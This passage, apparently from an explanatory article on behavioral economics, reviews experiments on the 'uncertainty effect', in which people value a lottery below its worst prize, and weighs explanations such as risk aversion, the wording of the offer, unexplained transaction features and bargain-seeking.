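*The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty* (2020), by Moon and Leif Nelson, extends this work in seven studies. The effect appeared when people named a price in answer to an open question, but not in ratings of enjoyment, in the time people were willing to wait or expected to spend, or in choices. Moon and Nelson also conclude that two explanations do not account for the gap between prices and ratings: that the two measures direct attention to different parts of the uncertainty, and that only buyers have to opt in. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Moon suggested that stated prices partly reflect what people think the market would charge.

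A low price may therefore be a poor guide to how much people want something. In two experiments, Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021, *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*) found that ratings on a simple scale predicted people's choices better than prices did, even when the ratings had no consequences.

The original study also found the effect in choices between a prize and $25 in cash, and Ahler and Sood reproduced this result with hypothetical gift cards. These findings pose a difficulty for Moon and Nelson's conclusion. The effect may appear in these choices because they resemble pricing questions. Someone who chooses a lottery ticket over $25 in effect pays $25 for it, so a belief that lottery tickets should be cheap could affect both answers.

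That cannot be the whole explanation, because each row of the Prague price list was also a choice between money and a prize, and the effect did not appear there or in Ahler and Sood's choices with real bonuses. The details of a choice task may matter a great deal. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences…*, report that context affects choices more than it affects stated prices, which could help explain why choice tasks with different wording, stakes and alternatives have produced different results.

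## Is the cause a dislike of risk, or something else about the offer?

Moon's 99 to 1 film lottery contained almost no uncertainty, yet people still priced it well below its worse prize. This is awkward for direct risk aversion, the idea that people dislike uncertainty itself. On that view, people work out what the prizes are worth to them on average, then subtract a cost for not knowing which one they will get. Let v(x) and v(y) be what a person would pay for the better and worse prizes outright, p the probability of the better prize, and c the cost of uncertainty:

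V(lottery) = p·v(x) + (1 − p)·v(y) − c

The lottery is then worth less than its worst prize whenever

c > p·[v(x) − v(y)]

The Chicago students would pay $45.00 and $26.10 for the two certificates, so the midpoint is $35.55. Any cost above $9.45 breaks internality, and their price of $16.12 for the lottery implies a cost of $19.43. The baseball card traders' prices imply a cost of $24.78, about four times the $6.15 needed to break it. These figures are upper estimates, because ordinary risk aversion can also pull a price below the midpoint. But at least $9.98 of the students' discount, the part below their price for the worse certificate, needs another explanation.

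Economists had considered such a cost before. *Why are lotteries valued less?* (Newman and Mochon, 2012) cites a 2004 article by Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker on the utility of gambling, which is the pleasure or displeasure people get from a gamble apart from its prizes. Newman and Mochon say that most formal models left this out because it allows violations of internality.

If people dislike uncertainty itself, that could help explain why they insure against small losses. Suppose someone faces a 10 percent chance of a $50 repair bill. The expected loss is $5, and expected utility theory implies that a person of ordinary means should pay barely more than that for a warranty, because $50 hardly changes their wealth. Someone who would also pay $4 to avoid the uncertainty itself would pay about $9.

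To fit the original results, however, this cost would have to fall sharply when the odds are unequal, as would the discount in the risk and return account.

### Lotteries with equal prizes

When the two prizes are worth the same, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so any dislike of uncertainty should produce a violation. Neither prize is better in this case, so Newman and Mochon used it to test the rival explanation that people value a lottery less because they expect to be disappointed if they miss the better prize.

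In the first experiment, 221 members of an online panel priced hypothetical purchases. Some priced two bookstore certificates outright, while others priced a lottery ticket that would "for sure pay one of two possible rewards". The second experiment, with 98 people in the analysis, replaced the lottery with an airline promotion. One group priced a coach ticket and a first-class ticket, and the other priced a coach ticket from an airline that would upgrade half of its buyers at random. The table gives the average prices.

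| Prizes | First prize | Second prize | Uncertain offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or $100, Barnes & Noble | $40.50 | $81.30 | $22.60 |
| $50 or $55, Barnes & Noble | $43.60 | $47.60 | $13.30 |
| $50 Barnes & Noble or $50 Borders | $40.30 | $39.90 | $14.20 |
| Coach or first-class flight | $248.60 | $378.70 | $181.10 |

People would pay about $40 for either of the $50 certificates but only $14.20 for a ticket that was certain to win one of them. Disappointment cannot explain the difference. Newman and Mochon concluded that the results fit direct risk aversion, but that would mean people valued the ticket about $26 less because they didn't know which of two bookstores the certificate would be for. The experiment had no comprehension test, so some people may have thought the ticket could win nothing, despite the words "for sure".

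The airline experiment is better evidence on that point, because nobody offered a coach ticket could reasonably think they might end up with no ticket. It also avoided the word "lottery", which might put people off on moral grounds or remind them of state lotteries, whose tickets cost more than they return on average. The chance of an upgrade still lowered the average price by $67. The median prices were almost the same, at $200 and $197.50, so the typical buyer may have cared much less about the promotion than the averages suggest.

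### The same prizes under another name

In *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept*, Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein (2013) tested the effect of the word directly by keeping the prizes and odds the same and changing only what they called the offer. In their first experiment, with 119 people recruited online, the prize was an electronics store card worth either $10 or $20. Five randomly selected participants received $20 and a chance to buy at a price fixed in advance. Among people who correctly named $10 as the lowest possible outcome, the average they would pay was $9.52 for a "gift card" of uncertain value, but $5.68 for a "lottery ticket" that would "for sure" yield one of the two cards. More people answered correctly in the lottery group (95 percent) than in the gift card group (76 percent), so misreading cannot explain the lower lottery price.

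Their second experiment compared buyers with sellers, using 418 people and hypothetical prices. Buyers stated the most they would pay for the offer, while sellers imagined they already owned it and stated the least they would accept.

| Possible certificates | Buyers, "gift certificate" | Buyers, "lottery ticket" | Sellers, "gift certificate" | Sellers, "lottery ticket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 or $100 | $23.04 | $14.25 | $36.40 | $35.46 |
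| $50 or $100 | $42.64 | $25.60 | $49.68 | $50.74 |
| $50 or $200 | $44.62 | $28.75 | $74.97 | $73.97 |

The label lowered buying prices by more than a third but hardly affected selling prices. Raising the better prize from $100 to $200 also had little effect on buyers. The average buying price across both labels rose by about $3, which could be chance, while the average selling price rose by $24.

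Yang and colleagues attribute this to people's fear of a bad deal. A buyer will pay no more than the lower of the market price and their own valuation, and a seller will accept no less than the higher of the two. Buyers therefore look for reasons why an offer might be worth less, including a name that sounds risky, while sellers start from the average prize.

The researchers use the selling prices to rule out anchoring, in which the word "lottery" would remind people of cheap tickets and lower every price they state. But their own rule allows a related explanation. If the word makes people think the market price is low, buyers will offer less, while sellers who value the prize above that price will ask the same amount. The selling prices therefore don't rule out Moon's suggestion that stated prices partly reflect beliefs about the market.

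In a third experiment, with 533 people, "raffle", "coin flip" and "gamble" had much the same effect as "lottery ticket". Average buying prices for the $50 or $100 certificate were $20 to $28 under these four names, and $43 to $44 when it was called a "gift certificate" or "voucher". Selling prices ranged from about $38 for the gamble to $50 for the voucher. That variation could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the experiment does not rule out a smaller effect on sellers.

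The fourth experiment applied risky names to offers without any risk. Some of the 605 participants priced a coin flip that paid a $50 gift certificate whether it landed heads or tails, and others priced a lottery ticket that was certain to yield the certificate. The four risky names ("lottery ticket", "raffle", "coin flip" and "gamble") lowered the prices of both the sure $50 certificate and the uncertain one. Yang and colleagues found no uncertainty effect when both offers had the same name. They did find one when they compared an uncertain offer under a risky name with a sure "gift certificate", as most earlier studies had done. In those comparisons, at least 34 to 58 percent of people valued the uncertain offer less, depending on the name, according to Simonsohn's method of comparing distributions.

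This explanation also fits the Prague bag experiment, in which Yang and colleagues classify both offers as having the same name. It does not explain the airline experiment, because neither "voucher" nor "promotional" sounds especially risky. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect has more than one cause.

A much larger replication has since supported the effect of the label on buying prices. It was part of SCORE, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program that repeated published findings in the social sciences. According to FORRT's entry on *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept*, in an online atlas of replications, 320 people priced the offer when it was called a gift card and 316 when it was called a lottery. The gift card price was higher (t = 3.08, p = 0.002). These conditions match the first of the four experiments. The replication did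 not compare a lottery with its worst prize or test selling prices.

The recorded averages appear to be in standard deviations, and they differ by 0.24, compared with about 0.7 in the original experiment. Effects commonly shrank in the program. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that about half of the 164 papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. They found that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. They also warn that a replication can share a confound with the original study, so that the result recurs but the interpretation is still wrong.

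### Paying to open a box

Mislavsky and Simonsohn think this happened with the uncertainty effect. Buying a lottery ticket or a coin flip is riskier than buying a gift card outright, but it also includes an unexplained step, since buyers aren't told why anyone would sell a gift card by flipping a coin.

*When Risk is Weird* calls a transaction "weird" if it includes a feature that lacks an explanation, whether from the seller, the buyer's past experience or the context. Customers would be suspicious if a restaurant charged them to open a box containing their lunch, but not if the box were a vending machine, because they would know why it was there. Novelty alone should not make a transaction weird. For example, someone signing for a payment on a tablet for the first time can easily see what the signature is for.

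Mislavsky and Simonsohn suggest that an unexplained feature lowers prices for the same reasons that people avoid bets with unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Buyers may feel that they lack relevant information, or suspect that the seller knows something they don't.

To separate the effect of risk from that of an unexplained feature, Mislavsky and Simonsohn added a condition with the feature but no risk. In their first study, people imagined a locked box containing a $50 Walmart card and a $50 Target card, and said what they would pay to open it and take one. For some people the cards were labeled, so they could choose, and for others the cards were unlabeled. A third group said what they would pay for the cards without the box. Another study replaced the box with a token that people could exchange for a card. Mislavsky and Simonsohn estimate that the box accounted for about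 two-thirds of the uncertainty effect in the first study, and the token for about three-quarters in the second. The token also removes an ambiguity in the box scenario, where people might have thought they would have to pay for the card again after opening the box.

These studies used prizes of equal face value, as Newman and Mochon had done, so the offers carried little risk. Study 4 used Target cards worth $50 and $100, with 604 participants and hypothetical prices. Study 6 used Amazon cards and real stakes, with 219 participants at a university laboratory. The table gives the average prices.

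| Offer | Study 4, box | Study 4, token | Study 6, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 card, bought outright | $43.50 | $43.50 | $38.70 |
| $50 card, through the box or token | $29.44 | $31.64 | $30.48 |
| $100 card, through the box or token | $51.47 | $65.93 | – |
| $50 or $100 card, through the box or token | $25.23 | $37.23 | $39.24 |

In Study 4, people would pay $18.27 less for the risky box than for a $50 card bought outright. But they would also pay $14.06 less when the box was certain to contain a $50 card, so the box itself accounts for 77 percent of the gap. The remaining $4.21 could be due to chance (p = 0.16). With the token, people would pay $5.59 more for the risky version than for the version certain to yield $50, though this difference could also be due to chance. The box also reduced what people would pay for a sure $100 card from $86.49 to $51.47.

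People still behaved as if they somewhat disliked risk. The midpoint of the prices for the sure $50 and $100 boxes is about $40, and the risky box fetched $15 less. The equivalent discount for the tokens is about $12. Ordinary risk aversion can explain all of the token discount and about $11 of the box discount. The discounts rise to about $40 for the box and $28 for the token if they are calculated from the prices of cards bought outright. An experimenter who ignored the unexplained feature would therefore greatly overestimate how much people dislike risk.

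In Study 6, 1 in 20 participants received a $100 bonus and had their decision carried out. The experimenters raised the price in steps of $5 until the participant refused. People would pay about the same for the risky box ($39.24) as for a $50 card bought outright ($38.70), so the strict uncertainty effect did not appear. That is still a low price for an even chance of $50 or $100. If a $100 card is worth twice as much as a $50 card, the outright price implies that the lottery should be worth about $58 to someone indifferent to risk. However, people would pay $8 less for the sure box than for the same card bought outright, a significant difference (p = 0.002). Based on the price of the sure box, the lottery should be worth only about $46, and the difference between that and the actual price is borderline significant (p = 0.08).

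These results undercut Simonsohn's 2009 conclusion. At least 62 percent of people may have valued the lottery below a certificate bought outright, but that is no longer good evidence that they dislike uncertainty, because they might also have valued a sure certificate less if it were sold in an equally puzzling way. *When Risk is Weird* counts Simonsohn among the researchers who replicated the effect without noticing the confound.

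The box may exaggerate how much of the original discount is due to the unexplained feature. In Study 5A, 600 people rated how "weird" various purchases were, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Buying a card outright averaged 1.35, the original lottery ticket 1.9 and the sure box 2.5. If people pay less for stranger purchases, strangeness should have lowered the price of the original ticket less than that of the box.

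### Risk without oddness

Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge that they had no condition that was risky without being "weird". If people would pay as little for an ordinary risky purchase as they did for the risky box, then risk alone would be enough to lower the price, and the unexplained feature would matter only when there was no risk. They think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

The missing condition is hard to create. Risk seems natural in a purchase such as a share in a company, but a share without risk would itself need explaining. The coin flip that pays $50 either way has the same problem. In Study 5A, people rated it stranger (2.4) than a coin flip with different prizes (2.1), because there is no reason to flip a coin if the result doesn't matter.

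Two experiments come close to the missing condition, and their results conflict. One is Yang and colleagues' gift certificate of uncertain value, which involves no ticket, coin or box. People did not value it below a sure $50 certificate. If this counts as an ordinary purchase, the result suggests that risk alone does not produce the effect. However, Mislavsky and Simonsohn include gift cards of unknown value among their examples of unexplained features. If the certificate does have an unexplained feature, it is unclear why that feature did not lower the price as the box and the token did.

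Buyers can easily see why an airline would advertise upgrades, so the airline promotion seems less puzzling than a locked box, yet the average price still fell. Perhaps people wondered why the airline would give away so many first-class seats, but this is a guess without a rating of how strange they found the offer.

The Prague bag experiment also poses a difficulty for Mislavsky and Simonsohn's account. Paying to draw a certificate from a bag seems at least as strange as paying to open a box, but the students valued the draw above the worse certificate. However, watching the demonstration may have removed their suspicion.

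An aversion to unexplained features can explain some findings that direct risk aversion cannot. *When Risk is Weird* cites research in which shoppers preferred a 10 percent chance of getting an item free to a certain 10 percent discount. Someone who generally dislikes uncertainty should prefer the discount, but shoppers know why stores run promotions, so the chance offer doesn't seem unexplained. However, people in these studies made choices or gave ratings rather than naming prices, and *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty* found the uncertainty effect only in open-ended pricing.

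Mislavsky and Simonsohn also tentatively explain why the effect disappeared at unequal odds. Real lotteries usually give a small chance of the larger prize, so a ticket with a 1 percent chance of $100 and a 99 percent chance of $50 looks familiar, while one with the odds reversed looks strange. In the original experiment, the median price was $37.50 for both tickets, even though one was almost certain to pay twice as much as the other. They note that people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight could also explain this.

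### Buyers looking for a bargain

Gao and Jung, of New York University, proposed another explanation in a 2019 conference poster. They think that people normally avoid naming a very low price for a gift card because it seems unfair, but that a coin flip feels like a game, so buyers try to make a profit and offer less. The work does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

In their first study, 397 people considered either a $50 Amazon certificate or a coin flip for $50 or $100, and rated what mattered to them when they thought about the price. Those facing the coin flip gave more weight to profit and less to fairness toward the seller. Three further studies, with 3,272 people, repeated this result, and a statistical analysis linked the profit motive to the lower prices. This doesn't prove that the motive caused the lower prices, since people who have offered a low price may describe themselves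 as bargain hunters afterward. In a separate study of 200 people, those who said they enjoyed taking risks did not offer more for the coin flip than those who said they avoided them, which is further evidence against direct risk aversion.

Gao and Jung then removed the chance of a bargain. They asked 400 people how much of $100 they would donate to a charity. People would give an average of $36.78 when a coin flip would choose between a preferred and a less preferred charity, compared with $28.49 for the less preferred charity alone. The uncertainty effect did appear in four other studies, in which people priced gift cards that would go to charity. A buyer can still get such a card for less than its fixed value, whereas a charity receives only what the donor gives. The coin flip was no less strange in the donation study, so strangeness alone was not enough to lower what people would give.

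The selling prices that Yang and colleagues collected fit this account less well. If a coin flip frees people to pursue profit, sellers should ask more for it than for a gift certificate. But on average, they asked $45.05 for the coin flip and $49.83 for the certificate.
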